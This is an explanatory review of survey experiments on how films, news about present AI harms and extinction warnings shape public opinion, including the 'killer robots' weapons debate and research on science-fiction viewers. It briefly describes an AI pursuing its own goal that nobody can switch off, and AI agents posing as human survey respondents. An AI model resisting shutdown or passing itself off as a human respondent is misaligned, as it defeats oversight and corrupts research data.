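# How fiction, present harms and catastrophe warnings shape public concern about advanced AI

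## What a framing experiment can show

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) may depend on how people hear about it. Films present AI as a robot that turns on its makers, news reports describe the harm it does today, and some scientists and campaigners warn that it could lead to human extinction. To find out how such messages affect opinion, researchers run survey experiments, in which they randomly give respondents different texts, images or wordings. Because the assignment is random, they can trace differences in the answers to what people saw. Many of these experiments compare frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that stress some aspects over others.

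Much of this work contrasts two sorts of danger. Near-term harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, misinformation, job loss, damage to children and energy use. Using an image generator to make fake pornography of a colleague is one example. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, for example because a very capable system pursues a goal of its own and nobody can switch it off. People disagree about which deserves attention. In 2023 a group of AI scientists and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics reply that such talk draws attention away from near-term harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this claim the distraction hypothesis and tested it with news headlines in *Existential risk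 narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

### How a survey experiment works

Researchers first recruit a sample, often from an online panel whose members answer surveys for pay. A computer assigns each person to a group at random. The treatment group reads the material being tested, such as five headlines about extinction, and the control group reads something unrelated or nothing at all. Everyone then answers the same outcome questions, and the researchers compare the groups' average answers.

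Random assignment lets a framing experiment test whether reading something changes people's concern about AI. In an ordinary survey, people who read alarming news about AI may be more worried than people who don't, but perhaps they read it because they were already worried. When researchers assign the reading at random, the groups are similar on average in age, politics, earlier worry and everything nobody thought to ask about. A difference in concern too large to attribute to chance is then evidence that the material caused it.

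A framing experiment is also less sensitive than an ordinary poll to which answers people are offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one (37% did in a recent survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation), which leaves fewer who report a positive view. Offering a middle answer shifts the results of the treatment and control groups alike, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the level in either one.

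Hoes and Gilardi showed their control group no headlines. If people who read about extinction differ from that group, part of the difference could come from reading anything about AI. Comparing them with people who read about present harms removes that explanation, but it doesn't show which set of headlines moved opinion. It is best to make both comparisons.

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a framing experiment, 500 in each group, and rate their concern about AI from 1 to 10. The control group averages 5.8 and the treatment group 6.2. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, is 2.5 in both groups.

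- Difference in means: 6.2 − 5.8 = 0.4 points
- Standard error: √(2.5²/500 + 2.5²/500) ≈ 0.158
- 95% confidence interval: 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.158, or about 0.09 to 0.71
- Standardised effect: 0.4 / 2.5 = 0.16 standard deviations

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample by chance. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the headlines probably raised concern, by an amount somewhere between trivial and noticeable. The standardised effect can be compared with results from studies that used other scales. The P value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, is about 0.011.

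Now suppose the same people also rated their support for a law on AI, and the groups differed by 0.05 points, with the same standard error. The interval runs from −0.26 to 0.36, so the headlines could have lowered support by a quarter of a point or raised it by a third of a point. The result therefore does not show that the headlines left support unchanged. Rejecting the distraction hypothesis requires showing that an effect is absent or negligible, and only a narrow interval around zero can show that.

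### Framing, priming and new information

Messages can change people's answers through priming, framing or new information. Priming brings an idea to mind before a question, so that it may weigh more in the answer. For example, a researcher primes people by asking about robot films before asking about AI regulation. Framing changes what a message emphasizes, so the same hiring software can be presented as a way to save time or as a threat to fair treatment. New information is something people did not already know, for instance that the median machine-learning researcher in one survey saw a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction from human-level AI.

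A simple model by Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, makes the difference exact. It treats an answer as a weighted sum of the considerations in a person's head. Let *a* be one consideration about AI, perhaps the fear of losing control of it, and *b* another, perhaps the hope of better medicine. In Coppock's numbers, the answers are:

- without any message: 0.5*a* + 0.2*b*
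- after a frame that stresses *a*: 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*
- after new information *c*: 0.5*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.3*c*

A frame, much like a prime, gives more weight to a consideration the person already had in mind, while information adds a new one. The effects can look alike on the day of the survey, but Coppock expected the extra weight to fade sooner than the new consideration.

Coppock tested this with 18 experiments on subjects such as gun control, free trade and the minimum wage, 14 of them repeats of other researchers' work. He asked the same people the same questions again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the original effect remained. The figure was 18% where he had predicted weak persistence because the treatment mostly brought existing ideas to mind, and 58% where he had predicted strong persistence because people had learned something new. Coppock admits that the sorting took judgement,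 since most real messages do several of these things at once. For example, a headline reporting a famous scientist's warning frames the issue and also tells some readers something new.

What happens after ten days is less clear. In the one experiment that Coppock followed for longer, newspaper opinion pieces kept 52% of their effect at ten days and 50% at thirty, which looks like a plateau. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave study of climate messages with 2,588 people, found less lasting effects. One week later, 32% of the effect remained for people who had seen a single message and 83% for those who had seen three, but by eight weeks the advantage of repetition had gone and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. The plateau may not apply to headlines about AI, because an opinion piece makes an extended argument and a headline seldom does.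 In the invented example, even the average loss would reduce the 0.4-point effect to about 0.18 points, and a follow-up with the same 1,000 people probably could not distinguish that from zero.

The effect of a frame may also fade because people encounter the opposing frame in the following days. Most experiments leave the opposing frame out. A respondent reads five headlines about extinction and nothing else, whereas a newspaper reader may find a scientist on the same page who dismisses the idea as hype. One-sided material is right for isolating a message's effect, but the result probably overstates the effect the message would have when people also encounter opposing views.

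### Concern, policy support, action and salience

Concern is how worried people are. Policy support is which rules they favour, and action is what they do, such as signing a petition or giving money. Salience is how high they rank an issue compared with others. Somebody can be very worried about AI, want strict rules for it, and still rank it far below rent and hospital waiting times when choosing how to vote. Campaigners who have raised concern may therefore be wrong to expect laws to follow.

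The clearest case of one outcome changing without the others comes from climate research. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, recruited 1,000 Americans who were sceptical about climate change. Two thirds of them read one of 60 news articles about climate change, and the rest read about space exploration or education. The climate articles raised belief and concern by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect for one short text on a polarised subject. Support for climate policy did not change overall, and neither did people's intentions to behave differently or the amount of their bonus that they gave to campaign groups. Policy support rose only among the weaker sceptics.

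It is harder to say why the effect stops at concern. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of the links among survey answers, suggests a possible reason in the case of AI. Support for legal regulation depended largely on how adequate respondents judged policy to be, and awareness did not translate directly into support. If so, a frightening headline would do little to raise support for a proposed law unless readers also thought the law would help. The study involved no random assignment, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

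A far larger experiment shows that the best message for one outcome may not help with another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a child of the next generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Gloomy messages about the consequences had the largest effect on sharing, increasing the share of people willing to pass on information on social media by 12.1 percentage points.

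The fourth outcome was effort on a tedious number-screening task, in which each page people finished funded the planting of a tree. No intervention increased the number of trees, and several, including the gloomy messages, reduced it. The design may partly explain this, because the interventions that reduced planting were also the longest and may have used up people's patience. After an adjustment for time, five of the 11 interventions did increase planting, but the gloomy messages were not among them. Those messages also appeared to lower policy support among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. If the experiment had measured only sharing, they would have looked very successful.

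### Short exposures, online panels and guesswork

Most treatments are very short. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports a median exposure of 101 seconds across ten years of such experiments in one leading journal. Short messages can have real effects, even on settled political attitudes. But the public has already had years of films and news about AI, so a two-minute experiment can measure only what a little more exposure adds, not the effect of those years.

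Many experiments also recruit from opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which can produce badly wrong national percentages. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%. This is less of a problem for experiments, because random assignment still makes the groups comparable. The result holds for the people who took part, but it applies to the whole country only if others would react similarly.

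Some survey respondents are now AI agents, programs that can fill in a survey on somebody's behalf. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested seven platforms for them. On Prolific, the platform that Hoes and Gilardi used, 6% of respondents failed at least one of five tests, not clearly more than the 2.4% among people questioned in person. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which social scientists have long used, 41% failed. Some of these may be humans who pasted in text. But the suspect respondents rated the use of AI to complete surveys as more ethical than the others did, a bias that is a problem for research on attitudes to AI.

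Human respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly to please them, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, at random, what the researchers expected. On average the effects did not change, and even paying participants for the expected answer changed them only in some cases. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately pushed participants towards an answer in 11 standard economics tasks to see how far demand could distort a result. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design normally takes care of the problem. That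 seems fair for effects of a decent size, but the invented effect of 0.16 is only just above the average bound, and someone who is asked about extinction after reading five headlines about it can easily guess which answer the researchers expect.

### Preregistration and multiple tests

Testing several outcomes separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, so when there is no real effect, one test in 20 gives a false alarm on average. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A researcher who reports only the significant outcome and leaves out the other 19 could then publish a chance result as a real effect.

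Preregistration guards against this. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data, so readers can check what they set out to test. Keeping to a registered plan can be uncomfortable. Coppock had registered a prediction of weak persistence for statements by US senators about the federal budget. After seeing the results, he thought "moderate" would have been a better forecast, but he kept the registered prediction in his analysis.

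A preregistered study can still run many tests, however. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across three experiments. Even if their headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual threshold would be expected to yield three or four significant results. Researchers therefore correct their P values. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by the number of tests. If the invented experiment had measured ten outcomes, its P value of 0.011 would become 0.11, and the rise in concern would no longer count as significant. Hoes and Gilardi report both raw and corrected values, and in one case 0.02 becomes 0.22.

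Correction makes a study more likely to miss real effects, which affects the two sides of the dispute over distraction differently. Showing that extinction warnings raise fear now takes stronger evidence, while the claim that they do not distract becomes easier to defend, because a small but real distraction is more likely to be reported as "not significant".

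## The "killer robots" label and opposition to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source, is arguably an example. Once it has found a target, the people who launched it can no longer stop it. A remote-controlled drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot decides what it hits. Opponents call autonomous weapons "killer robots", and since 2013 political scientists have tested whether that phrase, or the films it brings to mind, makes people oppose them.

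### Why campaigners used the phrase

In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The following spring a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated. Campaigners argued that public revulsion counted against autonomous weapons under the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. They later commissioned polls as evidence. *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reported that a December 2018 Ipsos poll across 26 countries found 61% opposed to autonomous weapons and 22% in support.

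Critics suspected that the label was producing the opposition. Gregory McNeal, writing in *Forbes* shortly before the launch, accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify complex legal and moral questions. If he was right, polls would be poor evidence of a public conscience, because campaigners would be measuring a fear they had created. A reader of the political science blog Duck of Minerva had the opposite worry, that comic-book language would make a serious issue easier to belittle.

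Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replied that the campaigners she had talked to wanted the phrase mainly for the media, and that it seemed to have worked. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events. She also cites two 2014 articles by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Some campaigners clearly thought films could help their case. Interviews can show this, but an experiment is needed to find out whether the public reacted as they hoped.

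Military officials used the films too. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) quotes General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, warning in 2016 of "a Terminator without a conscience". The US deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, asked how his country should respond if its competitors "go to the Terminators". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell objected that the comparison was unrealistic, although Russell helped make a short film, *Slaughterbots*, which he considered closer to the real technology.

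### The 2013 label test

Carpenter (2013) tested McNeal's charge in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for her between 10 and 12 May 2013. All read that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire without a human in the loop. Carpenter then varied the wording of two questions, with 500 people answering each version.

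| Question | Plainer wording | Wording closer to science fiction | Answers, both wordings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel about the trend toward using these in war? | "completely autonomous robotic weapons" | "completely autonomous lethal robots" | 55% opposed, 26% in favour, 18% not sure |
| Would you support this campaign for a global treaty? | "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" | "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" | 53% in support, 19% opposed, 28% not sure |

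The wording barely changed either answer. Carpenter concluded on Duck of Minerva that campaigners were voicing a concern the public already had, and that McNeal's charge appeared to be false.

The survey could have missed a small effect of the label, which limits how firmly the data support her. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the whole sample, but twice that, about 7 points, for a difference between two halves of the sample. Even if both halves had given identical answers, the label could have raised or lowered opposition by several points. An effect of that size would matter in a close vote, but it could not explain why opponents outnumbered supporters by 29 points. The survey results therefore contradict the claim that the label created the opposition.

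The wordings in the first question are also rather similar. Both mention robots and follow a description of machines that fire on their own, so anyone inclined to think of the Terminator had probably done so already. The second question is a better test because only one version contains the words "killer robots". But all respondents read that the treaty would require human involvement in every decision to take a life, which may have won more support than either name did. McNeal's complaint was about fear, while Carpenter asked about support and opposition, and a label might well make people more anxious without changing which policy they prefer.

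In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter reported that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. The active-duty figure is especially uncertain because a sample of 1,000 Americans contains very few active-duty soldiers. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* adds that opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right, and was concentrated among highly educated and well-informed people. Together, these findings do not suggest that the opposition came from a naive public frightened by a slogan.

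### Reminding people of films

The "killer robots" label reminds people of science fiction, and Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested a somewhat stronger reminder in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2018), which they also summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of successful films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this question after the questions about autonomous weapons. The other half answered it first, which primed them to have films in mind when they gave their opinion of the weapons.

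The reminder had no significant effect on opposition in the sample as a whole. Calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect either, even after Young and Carpenter adjusted for other influences on attitudes. They describe the 2013 result as an earlier exploratory analysis, so this may be a more careful look at the same question rather than an independent confirmation.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger still when they were asked about films first. Fiction therefore seems to influence this small group's views on the policy. Neither the "killer robots" label nor the film questions changed anyone else's opinions.

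Fans may have reacted differently because they had seen the films. If a prime only adds weight to ideas people already have, a list of titles would have little effect on someone who has seen none of them. But Young and Carpenter could vary only the wording and order of the questions, not how much science fiction people had watched. Fans may differ from other people in age, education or interest in technology, and those differences could also explain their reactions. Later surveys of science-fiction viewers' attitudes to AI have the same problem.

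The result for fans is also less precise than the result for the whole sample. Suppose the heaviest viewers made up a fifth of the 1,000. About 100 of them would have seen the film questions first and 100 last, and the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Only a large difference could reach significance with so few people, and significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a few thousand committed fans before relying on this result.

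The null result for everyone else also has a more awkward interpretation, which is that years of films may already have shaped their opinion, so one more reminder had no effect. Carpenter disputed the suspicion that Hollywood is behind the opposition. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), she pointed out that American fiction about armed robots is varied and often not apocalyptic, so it's unclear why only the frightening stories would have shaped opinion. She also found that when respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and they wrote instead about philosophical, moral and tactical objections. Their answers are some evidence against Hollywood's influence, although people don't always know where a fear came from.

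### Whether to measure opinion with or without context

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that most Americans dislike autonomous weapons in principle, but wanted to know whether they would still object once a government had made its case. In an experiment published in *Research & Politics* in 2016, he asked one group a question much like Carpenter's, without any context, and found 48% opposed, 38% in support and 15% unsure. Other groups read scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops, were more effective than the alternatives, or were no more effective.

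Support for autonomous weapons rose when they seemed more necessary. In a 2015 American experiment cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, support was 41% when the weapons were offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they protected American soldiers and worked better. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition means autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause.

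Carpenter disputed this on Duck of Minerva. She argued that leading questions can get almost any answer, so researchers who want to know what the public thinks should ask as neutrally as possible and then invite people to explain their answers. She also thought the scenarios were one-sided, because they told respondents that the weapons would save soldiers or work well but never that they might malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely. People in her own survey had raised all three risks unprompted. Her main objection was that "conscience" in the clause refers to what people find morally acceptable, whereas Horowitz had measured when they will set a moral objection aside for practical gain. She compared his approach to asking about torture in a scenario where a bomb is about to go off and torture is sure to work.

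In his reply, Horowitz denied having claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context, and found that it does. Most people know little about these weapons, he argued, so an answer given without context may be closer to a reflex than to a settled opinion, and in a real controversy politicians and campaigners will supply the context. Questions without context can also mislead researchers. Somebody who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones, and the researcher may mistake this for an objection to autonomy. Horowitz had left out negative scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he expected such scenarios to increase the opposition. He agreed that somebody should test them.

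Carpenter answered that she objected only to his inference about the Martens Clause, not to survey experiments. She seems to be right on that narrow point, since an argument can change people's answers even if their original objection was moral. But she also wrote that 50% of respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That is incompatible with 61% support unless the two figures describe different conditions.

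Horowitz makes the stronger argument about neutral questions. Carpenter's own survey introduced the weapons by contrasting them with drones under human control, which draws attention to the lack of human control. Her 55% is best understood as an estimate of opinion before a public debate begins, and the 20-point gap between the scenarios as an estimate of how much support one side could gain if nobody countered its arguments.

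### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

In a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the sort of concerns that Carpenter thought Horowitz had left out. In June 2022 they recruited 999 Americans through Prolific, who read about a United Nations force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force's commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between two drones. A human pilot controls one and picks the target, while a computer program controls the other and picks the target without further human input. Respondents said which drone the commander should use.

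The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One gave no figures for the danger to civilians. In three others, data from earlier operations showed that the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents was equal for the two drones, somewhat higher for the piloted one, or much higher for the piloted one. The fifth also described the risk as equal, and added that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing.

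The table compares the four versions that differ only in risk. Odds are the share of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, and each odds ratio compares a version's odds with those in the row above. The 7% is the researchers' figure, and the other percentages are approximate values derived from the odds ratios.

| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Odds ratio | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
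|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 (P = 0.034) | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 (P < 0.001) | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (P = 0.31) | about 66% |

Without information, people seem to assume that the autonomous drone is more dangerous than the piloted one. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put its risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% on average, against 37% for the piloted drone. But stating that the risks are equal raised support by only about 6 points, while giving the autonomous drone a modest safety advantage then raised support by nearly 50 points.

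One explanation is that many people mildly prefer a human pilot. Even a mild preference decides the choice when everything else is equal, which could explain why 93% chose the piloted drone. Most people give up that preference when the piloted drone is more likely to kill civilians. About a third of respondents still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer, so some of the opposition does not depend on accidents. The 7% who chose the autonomous drone when the two were equal are not comparable with the 26% who favoured autonomous weapons in Carpenter's survey, because she did not ask people to choose between two weapons.

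Telling people that officers would be accountable made no significant difference. Yet in a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone. Those who thought so were no less likely to choose that drone, and few respondents mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Perhaps people didn't believe the assurance, or it mattered less to them than who would be hit.

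The evidence on dignity is weaker because the researchers did not vary it at random. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the same people whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution device would violate a prisoner's dignity. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but the difference shrank when that drone was the safer option. Philosophers may also describe the concern in terms of dignity when most other people do not. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of drone, while 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical.

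These results conflict with the reasons people give in polls. In a 2020 Ipsos survey that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite, 66% of people who opposed autonomous weapons said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might malfunction. The risk of malfunction, the least common of the three reasons, had the largest effect in the experiment. People can sincerely hold a moral objection and still consider it less important than civilian lives. The experiment also made the trade-off unusually clear by presenting the error rates as established fact. In a war, the figures would probably come from the army that owns the drones, and its critics would dispute them.

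People in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to information about targeting risk in a preregistered experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so it is less likely that the Boko Haram scenario had inflated support.

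### From weapons to AI policy

These results may not show that campaigners on AI policy in general can talk about the Terminator without doing harm or good, mainly because killing without human control is an unusual use of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses, from decision support that involves no lethal force to fully autonomous killing. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was closely tied to opinions of that one use, but much less so to opinions of military AI as a whole. If the objection hardly extends to other military uses, it probably doesn't explain much about attitudes to hiring software or chatbots.

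General attitudes to AI predicted support for military AI better. People who saw AI as beneficial were considerably more supportive. People who saw more risk in it were also more supportive, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them regard military AI as a strategic necessity, perhaps because they think their own country must not be without such a dangerous technology. The survey did not randomly assign participants, so this explanation is a guess. But it gives campaigners a reason for caution, since people who become more worried about AI may come to want their own armed forces to have more of it.

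The null result for the label may not carry over to advanced AI either. A question about weapons that select and kill people is alarming whatever the weapons are called, so the phrase "killer robots" adds little. "Advanced AI" is much vaguer. A film robot might give people a concrete danger to picture, or it might make a warning about loss of control sound like fantasy, as the reader of Carpenter's blog feared it would with weapons. The weapons experiments cannot show which is more likely.

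The finding about accident risk is more likely to apply to other uses of AI where people can compare a machine's record with a human's, such as driving or medical diagnosis, than to extinction. The respondents who switched to the autonomous drone had figures from earlier operations, while people asked about a catastrophe that has never happened have to rely on expert judgement, argument and imagination.

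## Science-fiction viewing and attitudes to AI

In Young and Carpenter's experiment, Americans who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely than others to oppose autonomous weapons. But frequent viewers seem to like AI in general more than other people do. In March 2020, 67% of them favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction, according to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020). Paul Brewer, a communication professor who worked on the survey, called this "particularly fascinating" because films so often show AI as a danger.

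These percentages are dated, because the survey came more than two years before ChatGPT, when 59% of Americans had heard only a little about AI and 13% had heard nothing. Opinion was also more mixed than the support for development suggests. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Delaware's original report, adds that more than half of Americans worried that AI might eventually threaten the existence of the human race, so many people evidently wanted the technology despite that worry.

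### The Delaware survey in detail

NORC, a US research organisation, interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 adults online. It asked how strongly they favoured or opposed developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and "banning artificial intelligence altogether". The Delaware team reversed the scores for the question about a ban, then averaged all three into a scale from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive). People also said how often they watched science-fiction shows and films, choosing one of four answers from nearly every day to less than a few times a month.

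In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between viewers and others shrank after they adjusted for sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, trust in scientists and use of other media. Each step up in viewing was then associated with only 0.04 points more support, or about 0.12 points between the least and the most frequent viewers. This difference was not statistically significant, and its margin of error ranges from no difference to roughly a quarter of a point.

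NORC interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020. Those who had watched more science fiction in March had not become noticeably more or less supportive than the rest. People who followed technology news had become more supportive, perhaps because most of the coverage was favourable. Of 114 news stories about AI from that period, 55% presented it as progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control.

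Viewing did seem to matter when combined with other habits. The table shows the support, on the 0-to-4 scale, that Brewer and colleagues' model predicts for the autumn.

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

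Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news led fans to dismiss the menacing films as exaggerated, and that conversations focused on the frightening ones because they are more fun to discuss. They had predicted the pattern for news but made no prediction for conversation. I would be cautious about relying on either pattern, as they are. Together with a third combination, news and talk, these patterns explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes. The 1.77 also describes people at the top of two scales at once, and the sample probably contained few of them. People who follow technology news presumably talk about it too, so the two proposed effects would shift the same fans' attitudes in opposite directions.

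The survey also asked what first came to mind about AI. Robots were by far the most common answer, from 554 people. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people out of 1,936 named the Terminator or Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. Heavy viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger out of control, and people who mentioned science fiction were about as supportive of AI as those who did not.

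### Later surveys and other technologies

Most other surveys have found that fans view the technology in question favourably. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen, and those who had seen more felt more positive about robots. In *The Future of Farming*, Bingaman and Tellesen (2025) found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to support AI in farming. Researchers have found the same pattern for gene editing, therapeutic cloning and robotic space probes. Young and Carpenter are the exception in finding opposition among fans, perhaps because they asked about machines that kill people.

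The pattern extends to technologies that don't exist. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 Americans about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. Science-fiction viewers were more supportive of both, and the link was about twice as strong for mind uploading (0.31) as for terraforming (0.16). How immersed people said they felt while watching accounted for most of the link with support for terraforming. Viewers were also slightly more likely to expect people to develop terraforming, but no more likely to expect them to develop mind uploading.

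In a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, science-fiction viewers were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

### Why the surveys cannot show what films do

People who already like technology may choose to watch science fiction, in which case the films needn't have changed anyone's mind. In the Delaware survey, 63% of people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa favoured developing AI, compared with 51% of non-users. The gap between science-fiction viewers and others was also 12 points. A general liking for gadgets could produce both gaps, though Brewer thought that using the assistants might be making people more favourable to AI.

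Frequent viewers may also differ from other people in age and sex. Women scored 0.21 points lower than otherwise similar men on the Delaware scale. If men made up 65% of frequent viewers and 45% of everyone else, this difference would make frequent viewers only 0.04 points more supportive on average, so sex alone cannot explain much. But several such differences could add up, and education and trust in scientists both predicted support for AI.

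Adjusting for these differences helps, but it can also remove part of the effect of watching science fiction. A film might get someone interested in AI and lead her to read technology news, which then affects her attitudes. Brewer and colleagues held news reading constant, which would exclude this influence. They were right to do so if an existing interest in technology leads people both to watch science fiction and to read the news, but a survey can't show which is the case.

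Viewing is also hard to measure. A question about "science fiction" groups people who watch *Star Trek*, with its likeable android Data, with people who watch *The Terminator*. More careful questionnaires name the films. *Great Expectations*, a study of what people expect from social robots, lists 16 films and series and asks which ones people have seen and how well they remember them. But people still forget what they have watched, and if they forget at random, the survey will understate any real link between viewing and attitudes. If robot enthusiasts remember robot films better than other people do, the survey will show a link even where the films had no effect.

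### How a story could change beliefs

Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed from research on television in the 1970s, holds that repeated viewing leads people to see the world as television portrays it. If most films show AI turning on people, fans should expect it to do so and like it less. The Delaware results don't fit that prediction, but they don't refute the theory, because fans also see helpful machines. In Riek and colleagues' survey, three films with kindly robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, contributed to the positive attitudes. Cultivation theory would predict this, although people who already liked robots may have chosen those films.

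A film can also supply a vivid example of an AI takeover. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Somebody who can picture Skynet may therefore find a takeover more plausible without wanting less AI research. The Delaware scale cannot test this because it covered only development, funding and a ban, and not how likely viewers thought a takeover was.

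David Kirby, who studies science in film, argues that a film works like a prototype, showing a large audience what a technology could do. Even a frightening film can make the technology exciting. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, created enthusiasm for developing it. Kirby's account would explain the survey finding that fans of often gloomy films are keen on AI, but the simpler idea that enthusiasts choose science fiction explains it equally well.

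Campaigners worry about a fourth possibility, that films make a real danger look like fiction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public over AI risk, argue that *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* help people imagine a loss of control but leave them thinking that it belongs with superhero villains. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who thought that the dominant stories, whether of salvation or takeover, distract people from what AI can actually do. Both papers offer informed opinions about audiences, but neither tested how audiences respond to films.

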